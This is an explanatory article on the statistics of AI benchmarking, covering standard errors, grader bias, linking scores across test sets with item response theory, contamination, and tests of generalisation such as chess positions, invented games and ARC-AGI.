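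A tester can account for groups in the standard error by resampling whole groups. Thousands of times, a program draws groups at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. The spread of these scores estimates the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples rewordings of the same question together in this way. The free software *evalci* (2026) analyses paired and grouped results. But with only a few groups, the usual corrections give ranges that are too narrow. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the groups remained reliable on small sets.

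### Problems that are too easy or too hard

A problem that every model solves, or that none does, can't show which model is better. Suppose one model makes half as many mistakes as another. If they score 75% and 50%, detecting the difference at the same 5% level and 80% power takes about 55 problems each. If they score 99% and 98%, it takes about 2,300. Scores near 100% look precise because their standard error is small, but the differences between models shrink faster than the standard error does.

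Problem sets that are too hard also separate models poorly. A model that fails all 50 problems in a set could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%, and two such models could differ several-fold in ability. Wang points out that one success on a very hard problem, such as an important open problem, can be very informative. But the harder the problem, the more likely the model is to fail, and we learn almost nothing from a failure.

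The most useful problems are those that the models solve about half the time. The problem writers' difficulty ratings are a poor guide to which problems these are. When NIST researchers used the answers of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the estimates were only weakly related to the writers' labels. This is another reason to try a sample of problems on current models first. Partial credit can also help, because a mark out of seven can distinguish between two models that both fail to finish a proof.

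### Mistakes in grading

More problems and more attempts don't correct a grader's systematic errors. If a grader rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, true accuracies of 90% and 85% are measured as 86% and 81.5%. The gap shrinks to 4.5 points, and detecting it on separate sets takes about 1,050 problems per model instead of 680. The models stay in the same order because the grader's error rates are the same for both. A grader that favours one model can reverse the order, however large the test is.

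MathArena's team compared graders on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six proof problems. Three language models marked each solution, and then people reviewed all the marks.

| Solutions written by | People | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
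| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Gemini gave Claude's solutions 66.1%, 19 points more than human graders did. Favouring its own work can't be the main explanation, because Gemini marked its own solutions only 11 points higher than the human graders did. Gemini and Claude both seem to have been too lenient with flawed proofs, which helped the weakest solver most. Gemini's marks put GPT-5.4 about 29 points ahead of Claude, while the human marks put it 48 points ahead.

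The team used the lowest of the three judges' marks, after a second round of marking if the judges disagreed by too much. The resulting marks came within a point of the human scores for all three solvers. This agreement may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the human reviewers could read the judges' explanations. For the two geometry problems, the reviewers also assumed that the judges had together found every error, so they probably missed any mistake that all three judges missed.

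Clear marking rules matter as much as the choice of grader. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that small ambiguities in the marking scheme were a major reason automatic and human marks disagreed. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), an earlier test on the 2025 olympiad, four expert judges first practised on three problems from the year before to settle such ambiguities. Anyone using an automatic grader should check a random sample of its marks by hand, including answers it accepted. Even if a check of 100 marks finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 3 or 4%.

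### What to report with a score

A report should give the number of problems, the number of unrelated groups they come from, the number of attempts per problem and how the tester combined those attempts. It should also give a 95% range and say whether the range applies only to these problems or also to others like them. Published ranges are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Solomon Messing that found typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a stated range of 3 points either way should be 6 points either way.

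Anthropic's score of 91.33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on ArXivMath, for example, came from four runs on 49 problems. If the problems are unrelated, the standard error formula gives a margin of roughly 4 to 8 points either way for the model's score on similar problems. The margin is about 4 points if the four answers to each problem varied as much as answers to different problems, and about 8 if they were always all right or all wrong. The model's results on each problem would narrow this down.

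A comparison of two models should state the difference between their scores. Here is an invented example: "Model A solved 306 of 340 problems and model B solved 289 of the same 340, with one attempt each. A solved 27 problems that B missed, and B solved 10 that A missed. The difference is 5.0 points, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 8.5." Publishing each model's result on every problem lets others make the same comparison with a model tested later.

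The report should also describe the grader, its error rate in a hand check, and the test settings. Settings can affect a score more than the random variation that the standard error measures. When MathArena raised the limit on tool calls for Project Euler problems from 20 to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%.

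## Comparing models that sat different test sets

If last year's best model solved 60% of last year's problems and this year's best model solves 60% of this year's, we can't tell from the scores alone whether models have improved. Two test sets on the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, for example, a version of GPT-5 mini scores 78% on a mock AIME but only 19% on FrontierMath.

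Comparing two models that took different test sets requires linking, which means putting their scores on one scale. Linking works only if the sets have something in common, such as models, problems or human contestants.

### What the sets can share

Exam boards have the same difficulty, because each year's candidates take a new test and a pass should mean the same every year. Their methods, known as test equating, require that the same people take both tests, that two randomly chosen groups each take one of the tests, or that the tests share some questions. Language models are easier to compare than people in one way. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that models don't get tired and can be reset, so taking one test needn't affect the next.

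The most reliable method is to run last year's models on this year's problems. If the old model scores 35% and the new one 60%, the tester can compare them without estimating how hard the problems are. But the developer may have withdrawn the old model, or the problems may be too hard for it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Adding some easier new problems lets a tester see differences between weak models.

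Anchor problems are the next best choice. The tester keeps, say, 40 of last year's 200 problems in this year's set, so that the new model answers some of the same questions as the old one. This works even if the old model is no longer available, because its answers are on record. The anchors should cover the same topics and range of difficulty as the rest of the set. Their weakness is that the new model may have seen them in training.

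Without anchors, a tester can compare two models through a third that took both test sets. If the third model does worse on the new set, that set is probably harder. This requires no new runs when both of its results are already available. But the old and new models never answer the same question, so the comparison depends on the difference in difficulty between the sets being the same for them as for the third model.

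MathArena's researchers used human contestants' ranks to compare two years of AIME. This method is a last resort, because problems that are harder for people are often not harder for models. For example, people find Math Kangaroo, a contest mainly for middle-school children, much easier than AIME. Yet according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3% on Math Kangaroo's picture-based problems and 78.3% on MathArena's text-only contests, which are harder for people.

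### A worked example

Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Set A (last year) | Set B (this year) |
|---|---|---|
| Z, an old model, now withdrawn | 45% | not tested |
| X, the linking model | 60% | 40% |
| Y, a new model | not tested | 60% |

We can estimate Y's score on A by comparing X's odds of a right answer on the two sets. X scored 60% on A, which is 1.5 right answers for every wrong one, and 40% on B, which is 0.67, so its odds are 2.25 times as high on A. If the same is true of Y, whose odds on B are 1.5, its odds on A would be 1.5 × 2.25 = 3.375, which is a score of about 77%. Simply adding X's 20-point difference to Y's score would be a mistake, because that method would give a model with 90% on B a score of 110% on A.

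Testers usually work with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, because it lets them add instead of multiply. The logit is 0 for a score of 50%, 0.41 for 60% and −0.41 for 40%. B is therefore 0.81 logits harder than A. Y would score 1.22 logits on A, and Z's 45% is −0.20 logits, so Y leads Z by 1.42 logits.

Now suppose that X had seen some of set A in training and would otherwise have scored 50% on it. B is then only 0.41 logits harder than A, Y would score about 69% on A, and Y's lead over Z falls to 1.01 logits. X's exposure therefore distorts the comparison between Y and Z, even though neither had seen any of the problems. Y's lead over X on B is 0.81 logits in either case, because both models sat that set.

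The calculation also assumes that the two sets have equal discrimination, meaning that a given difference in ability changes the odds by the same factor on both. If B separated models twice as sharply as A, Y's lead over X would be only 0.41 logits on A, and its lead over Z would again be 1.01. The tester can't detect this with one linking model, but with two, the tester can check whether the gap between them is larger on B than on A.

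Chance adds further uncertainty. With 100 problems in each set and one attempt at each, the standard error of each score is about 5 points, or 0.2 logits. Y's lead over Z is calculated from four such scores, so its standard error could be as high as 0.4 logits, which would give a 95% range of about 0.6 to 2.2 logits. Y is almost certainly better than Z, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

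### The item response model

Item response theory extends this calculation to many models and problems at once. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

P = sigmoid(a(θ − d)) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where a is the problem's discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and if a is 2, it succeeds 88% of the time. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every problem the same discrimination, as in the worked example.

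To fit the statistical model by maximum likelihood, a program starts with rough values for every ability, difficulty and discrimination. It calculates how probable the recorded right and wrong answers would be with those values, then adjusts the values until the answers are as probable as possible. The program estimates abilities and difficulties together, so a language model gets credit for solving problems that other strong models failed, even if its raw score is low.

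The tester has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves θ − d unchanged, and doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the discriminations gives the same predictions. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, and GPT-5 came out at 2.65. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better, because the zero is arbitrary.

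The missing zero is also why a tester can't link sets that share no model or problem. Without X in the worked example, adding any number to both Y's ability and B's difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same, so Y could be much better or much worse than Z. Some fitting programs will still produce an answer. The one that Ho and colleagues use starts all abilities and difficulties at zero and penalises large values, so it would give Y a definite lead or deficit without any evidence. Before trusting a linked scale, a user should check that shared models or problems connect all the sets.

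Comparing a model with others is also risky when it has few benchmark results. Ho and colleagues leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after allowing for guessing and similar effects. A score near 0% or 100% shows that a model is far below or above a test's difficulty, but not how far.

### How MathArena fills in missing scores

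MathArena wants to give each model one average over all its current problems, but running every model on every problem costs too much, and some models can't read images or use tools. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes how the team fills the gaps by fitting the item response model to the answers it has, calculating each model's probability of solving every problem, and averaging these probabilities. For example, if a language model with ability 1 hasn't attempted three problems with discrimination 1 and difficulties 0, 1 and 3, its expected scores on them are 73%, 50% and 12%, which average 45%.

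By this measure, the best model's average rose from 45% in May 2025 (o4-mini) to 84% about a year later (GPT-5.5). Both averages refer to the same problems, so they are comparable in principle. But many of those problems appeared after o4-mini did, so problems it never attempted probably account for much of its average.

The team checked whether the rankings depend on the details of the method. Giving every problem the same discrimination hardly changed the order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. When the team removed one family of tests at a time, nine of the top ten models always stayed in the top ten, though one moved by five places. These checks show that the rankings are fairly stable, but they don't measure whether the filled-in scores are accurate. A better test of accuracy would be to hide some known scores and see how closely the method predicts them.

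Even an accurate method for filling in scores can't predict the effect of a missing ability. If a model can't read images, its filled-in score on a picture-based contest shows how well a model of similar general ability that can read images would do.

### Joining whole benchmarks

Most published results give only a model's average score on a benchmark, not its answer to each problem. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind therefore treat each benchmark as a single problem with its own difficulty and discrimination, which they call its slope. They fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but overlapping results connect easy old tests to hard new ones.

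On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random, and the rate was usually between 0.43 and 0.64. But when they added about 100 results from before 2023, the estimate fell to 0.42. It therefore depends at least as much on how far back the data goes as on which benchmarks are included.

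Using averages means that splitting a benchmark in half would double its weight, even though the problems and answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues also think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them yet, so most scores are on the flat bottom part of the curve, where a large change in ability barely affects the score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of this scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. The current method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. In Epoch AI's published figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (90% range 142.6 to 147.3) and o3 scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The ranges overlap, so the index gives only moderate evidence that o3 is better.

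Two of the benchmarks show why the slope matters. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
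| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A 24-point jump on ARC-AGI and a 10-point jump on WeirdML can therefore reflect the same improvement in a model. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI scores might conclude that progress had suddenly sped up.

Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. According to its *FAQ*, the two fixed points, 130 and 150, may also change. Anyone comparing two index scores should take both from the same edition.

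### Leaks, withdrawals and changed settings

Leaked anchors make progress look faster than it is. Suppose an old model solved 50% of the anchor problems and a new one would solve 60% if it had seen none of them, but some were in its training data, so it solves 75%. Its true lead is 0.41 logits, but its lead measured on the anchors is 1.10. The rest of the new set then also looks harder than it is, because the new model scores lower on it than its inflated anchor score predicts.

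Exam boards stop using a question as an anchor if it has become easier compared with the other anchors, an effect called item drift. This works if only a few anchors have leaked, but if all of them have, none stands out. A tester can detect this by running an old model with public weights on every problem in the new set, including the anchors. If the new model leads the old one by 1.10 logits on the anchors but only 0.41 on the new problems, the anchors have probably leaked. Problems that a tester has already sent to a commercial developer's servers are the riskiest anchors for that developer's next model.

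Ho and colleagues looked for similar distortion in their own scale. They compared models' abilities on benchmarks that any leading developer had reported with their abilities on benchmarks that no leading developer had reported. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but chance could easily produce that difference. The comparison is also crude, because a developer can report a benchmark without training for it.

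Once a model is withdrawn, testers can no longer use it to link new test sets to earlier ones. The best protection is to run several models with public weights, from weak to strong, on every new set. Versions that share a name can also differ in ability. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and the October version 1.97, a difference equal to more than three months of progress at the frontier. If a tester ran the June version on set A and the October version on set B and treated them as one linking model, B would look easier than it is, and the lead of a new model tested on B over an old one tested on A would look too small.

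Changes in test settings can distort a comparison as much as contamination can. Anthropic reported 65% for the October version on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributes the difference to settings. That gap is 0.42 logits, about the same as the contamination in the worked example. MathArena's team found that the phrase "think step by step" in its prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. Claude Opus 4.6 kept running out of tokens on hard problems until the team turned on a setting despite a software warning against it.

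A tester who changes the tools or the thinking budget (how much text a model may write before answering) should rerun the linking models on both sets with the new settings. Otherwise the apparent difference in difficulty between the sets includes the effect of the new settings. Raising the limit on tool calls doubled DeepSeek-v3.2's score on Project Euler, a gain of 1.10 logits on the same problems. When Ho and colleagues had results from several settings, they used the highest score, which favours models that people have tested more often.

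### Problems chosen because models fail them

Choosing problems that current models can't solve makes a set last longer, but it biases comparisons with those models. MathArena's Apex set consists of the 12 sound problems that Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 had all failed. A companion set, Apex Shortlist, contains another 48 problems that at least one of the four had failed at least once. The best score on Apex has since reached 80%, but part of the rise from zero comes from how the problems were selected.

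This kind of selection can create a gap between equally good models. Suppose X and Y each solve 60 out of 100 problems, including 45 that both solve. If a tester keeps only the 40 that X failed, X scores 0% and Y, which solved 15 of them, scores 37.5%. Running X again on those 40 would correct for bad luck on the first attempt, but the set would still be full of problems that happen to be hard for X.

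The comparison is correct on the full pool of 100 problems, so a tester who selects problems this way should save the results on those left out. The tester can also select problems using models that won't be compared. Scores on Apex are more useful for comparing models released after the selection, although a successor to GPT-5 may share some of its weaknesses. Apex also can't be linked to another set through the four models' original scores, because a score of zero has no finite logit.

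### Long chains and uneven abilities

Errors build up when a tester links each year's set only to the next. Suppose each set has 100 problems and each link relies on one model that scores about 50% on both sets. Each link then has a standard error of about 0.28 logits. After five links the standard error is about 0.63, so a comparison between the first and last sets could be off by more than a logit. Using more models for each link would reduce this error.

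Biases add up faster because they don't cancel out. If every linking model has seen the older set but not the newer one, and this adds 0.41 logits to each link, five links overstate progress by about 2 logits, which is more than Y's lead over Z in the worked example. Running a few of the oldest models on the latest set avoids the chain. If that isn't possible, a tester can compare two routes between the same sets. If linking A directly to C gives 0.5 logits but linking them through B gives 1.5, and chance can't explain the difference, at least one of the links is wrong.

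The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. In MathArena's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beats GPT-5.4 by 3.5 points on final-answer contests but loses by 21.5 points on BrokenArXiv, which tests whether models claim to prove false statements, so no single ranking can describe both results. Ho and colleagues found similar exceptions to their scale's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

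These differences can bias a link. A tester who used only Claude models to link a general test to a programming test would probably underestimate how hard the programming test is for other models. Using models from several developers reduces the problem, as does linking each subject separately. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for some subjects. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with 160 overall. But because the method scales each subject's index to the level of the general one, these indexes can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in other subjects.

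### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Even a well-linked scale may not show how much better one model is than another. In the worked example, Y leads X by 0.81 logits and Z by 1.42, but that doesn't mean Y's advance over Z is 1.75 times its advance over X. Lewis argues that scales like the Epoch Capabilities Index can rank models but can't measure the distances between them.

Part of this argument is about which curve should relate ability to test score. On the sigmoid curve, going from 88% to 99% takes a larger gain in ability than going from 50% to 88%. On a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, the step from 88% to 99% takes less than a third of the gain needed to go from 50% to 88%. Ho and colleagues found that both curves fit the data about equally well, so the data can't be used to tell which step is larger. Lewis concedes that the choice makes little difference overall. Index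 scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so most reasonable curves would produce a similar graph.

Lewis mainly objects that benchmarks change along with the models. The index assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. If the shapes vary, the data determine only the order of the models. Benchmark makers also choose tasks that separate current models, which could stretch some parts of the scale. Education researchers have a similar problem when they link tests for children of different ages, which is called vertical scaling. According to Lewis, children's progress can seem to speed up or slow down depending on the scaling method, and little evidence shows which method is right.

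Epoch AI takes the opposite view in its FAQ, saying that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. But even the claim about impressiveness is doubtful, because Ho and colleagues put the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, yet many people found the second less impressive. They suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the data on GPT-3 are too sparse.

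The choice of scale can also change the apparent pace of progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. It is also 1.3 doublings, or about 6 or 7 points on Epoch's index at Epoch AI's rate of 5 points per doubling. Both descriptions are correct, but neither measures how much more useful the new model is.

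The dispute matters most for claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI reports that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A smooth distortion of the scale could turn a straight line into a curve, but only a sudden change in the scale could put a sudden bend in the line at that point.

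Lewis suggests that such a change happened. Many new reasoning and programming benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, and their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. If the new benchmarks favour reasoning models, switching to them could make progress look faster. METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024, but METR's tasks change from very short to longer ones at about the same point, so this may not be independent evidence. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no such acceleration. Lewis acknowledges that the evidence would also fit a real acceleration that the index measured correctly.

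Ho and colleagues estimated that progress nearly doubled in speed in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so the result doesn't settle whether the acceleration was real. The evidence would be stronger if the acceleration also appeared on a fixed set of new problems that all the models had attempted.

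Many comparisons don't need each logit to represent an equal step in ability. Ho and colleagues also estimate how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of a given ability, which mainly requires identifying equally capable models. A tester can also report a gain as a predicted score on a named set, such as "Y would solve about 77% of set A, where Z solved 45%." Others can check this prediction if they get access to Y, and it doesn't depend on the steps being equal.

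## Telling a new question from a new kind of question

A model that does well on this year's mathematics contest may have been trained on thousands of similar problems, so its score doesn't show that it could handle a kind of problem it wasn't trained on. To test that, a tester has to change the kind of problem as well as the questions.

### How much practice on the type is worth

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the phrase "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of what a test will ask for. They measured its effect on 56 base models, which ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones, because around then developers began to describe practices such as mixing instruction exercises into pretraining. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted the formula

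score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and α is how fast scores rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on both tests. Models with more pretraining still scored higher, so the practice didn't simply make all the models equal.

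Leaked test questions could have produced the same advantage, so the team also changed the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles below) and HellaSwag (common sense). Testers normally score these by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no clear advantage in that format. When the team listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Leaked questions should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple-choice questions is a better explanation.

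Before the models had equal practice, the Qwen 1.5 family seemed clearly stronger than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Models since November 2023 had also seemed to achieve more than earlier ones with the same computing power, but equal practice shrank that apparent gain to between a fifth and a sixth of its original size.

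The newer models would probably have kept most of their 19-point advantage on GSM8K if tested on a fresh set of grade-school problems, because the advantage came from practice on that type of problem. They were better at such problems, but not necessarily at reasoning in general. These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show how much of today's scores comes from practice. Developers now do far more of this kind of training.

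The Pythia result also shows that a model can score low on an unfamiliar kind of test even when it has the ability to do better. Before practice, models needed about as much pretraining as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia to beat guessing on MMLU, but after 64,000 practice examples, the amount of pretraining the 410-million-parameter version had was enough.

### What "out of distribution" can mean

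Researchers often call an unfamiliar problem "out of distribution", meaning it comes from a different source than the training data or has features that the training data lack. If a commercial model's training data are secret, outsiders can only guess whether a problem is out of distribution by looking at how common that kind of problem is in publicly available material.

The term has an exact meaning when researchers control the training data. For *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a small chess model on about 528 million positions. They first removed every position that can arise only when a pawn has reached the far side and become another piece, such as a board with three white queens. The model made legal moves in all the ordinary test positions and in about 97% of test positions of the kind they had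 removed. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it made legal moves 90% of the time.

The quality of the moves fell more sharply. The model chose the same move as Stockfish, a very strong chess program, in 56% of ordinary positions, about 30% of positions of the removed kinds and 2% of the boards full of knights. But agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure when many moves are good, as is likely on a board where White has a dozen extra knights. Positions that are "out of distribution" can also differ widely in how far they are from ordinary chess. The model had seen neither three queens nor 15 knights, but three queens are much closer to ordinary chess.

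It is more useful to describe what has changed from a familiar problem. Suppose the training data contain this one: "Pens cost £2 for a pack of three. What do 12 pens cost?" (£8)

| What changes | Invented example | What practice could still supply |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | "Pens cost £4 for a pack of five. What do 20 pens cost?" (£16) | The whole method |
| The wording | "For every £2 you hand over, the clerk gives you three pens. You leave with a dozen. What did you pay?" (£8) | The method, once the model recognises the problem |
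| The combination of methods | "Pens cost £2 for a pack of three. You buy the smallest number that 4 people or 6 people could share equally. What do you pay?" (£8) | Each step, but not the plan |
| The rules | "The first pack of three costs £2. Each later pack costs as much as all the earlier ones together. What do 12 pens cost?" (£16) | Arithmetic and careful reading |
| The domain | "The shop shows no prices and may change them after each sale. Find the cheapest way to get 12 pens." | General habits, such as trying small purchases first |

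The order is only a rough guide, because a model trained on puzzles with odd pricing rules could do better on the fourth example than on the third.

### Close variants of simple tasks

Small changes to a prompt are enough to expose unreliable answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, arranged in families of four closely related variants. In one prompt, models had to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, they had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

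The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When they had to solve all four variants in a family consistently, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. About 73% of all the models' wrong answers were on visual tasks, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

A stricter score falls even if no variant is less familiar than the others. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The result is good evidence that strong models can't yet be trusted to get simple tasks right every time, but weak evidence that they fail to generalise. Many of the failures probably come from misreading the picture. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, so the error rates are higher than they would be on simple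 tasks in general.

### Familiar rules in unfamiliar positions

Chess problems can be moved further from familiar ones without changing the rules. For *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) assembled 500 positions at each of three distances from common play. Each of the most familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. They generated the next group by playing ten random moves for each side and removing any position found in the database. For the least familiar group, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

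The team measured how much worse each move was than the best one, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in expert games | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
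| Random squares | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them should follow them even on an unfamiliar board. This argument is persuasive for Gemini but less so for Claude, because nearly half of Claude's moves counted as illegal were answers in an invalid format. However, the team found the same overall pattern when it scored the moves in a different notation.

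The fall in move quality is harder to interpret because the random boards may also be more difficult. Leela Chess Zero, a program built for chess, never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 across the three groups, a 14-fold difference. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a similar 16-fold difference. Random boards are unfamiliar to Leela too, so its results don't measure difficulty alone. There were no human results for comparison.

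These results also come from models that did little or no reasoning before they answered. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 850 to 299 on the random boards and from about 51 to 12 on the common positions. In absolute terms, reasoning helped far more on the random boards, although GPT-5 also used about five times as many tokens there. Pleiss and colleagues point out that the ratio between the two losses grew from 16 to 25, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. But the ratio grew mostly because the loss on common positions was already close to zero.

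### Games invented for the test

Games with new rules test a model on something further from what it has practised. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's model o1 to invent 1,000 two-player games and write the code to run them, which cost $1,162. For each game, they trained a program by having it play against itself, and saved four versions during training. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, which showed that a good player could win. This and other checks left 126 games. Each language model played 30 rounds of every game against the weaker version.

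Models without special training in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 7% to 10% of their games. The reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won 31% to 36%. These models are old now, but the gap suggests that reasoning helps with rules a model has just read.

It is less clear that the rules were new. In one of the games, Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and no claimed square may touch another. The last player able to move wins. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's moves, a trick found in many puzzle books. Verma and colleagues checked that no two of the games had code that was too similar, but they didn't compare the games with existing ones. Their filters also removed most of the combat games and raised the share of number games from 20% to 37%, probably because number games are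 easier to program.

In *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), Epoch AI tries to prevent practice by keeping the game secret, and it publishes neither the prompts nor the models' answers. The test consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model must find the single best move in each. The design copies Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), so the chess test can serve as a familiar control. If a model improved equally on both, that would suggest its gains were not limited to chess.

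Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models had improved on the secret game by August 2026, and considers it unlikely that developers had trained them on it. Keeping the game secret makes it hard for developers to prepare for it deliberately, but it also keeps readers from judging how unusual the game is. A test of 100 positions can show how well a model plays this game, but it covers only one unfamiliar game.

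### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to measure how well a system learns new tasks. In the first two versions, the system gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games instead. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps some of the games hidden. Players aren't told the rules or goals and have to discover them by playing. The fewer actions they need, the higher they score.

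Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported. Eight months later, the best models had almost perfect scores. These figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
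| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

The last three models score close to the leaders on ARC-AGI-1 but can hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. The ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles may have become a familiar kind of problem, on which even a weaker model does well after enough practice. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires a model to remember and plan over many steps, which could explain the difference instead.

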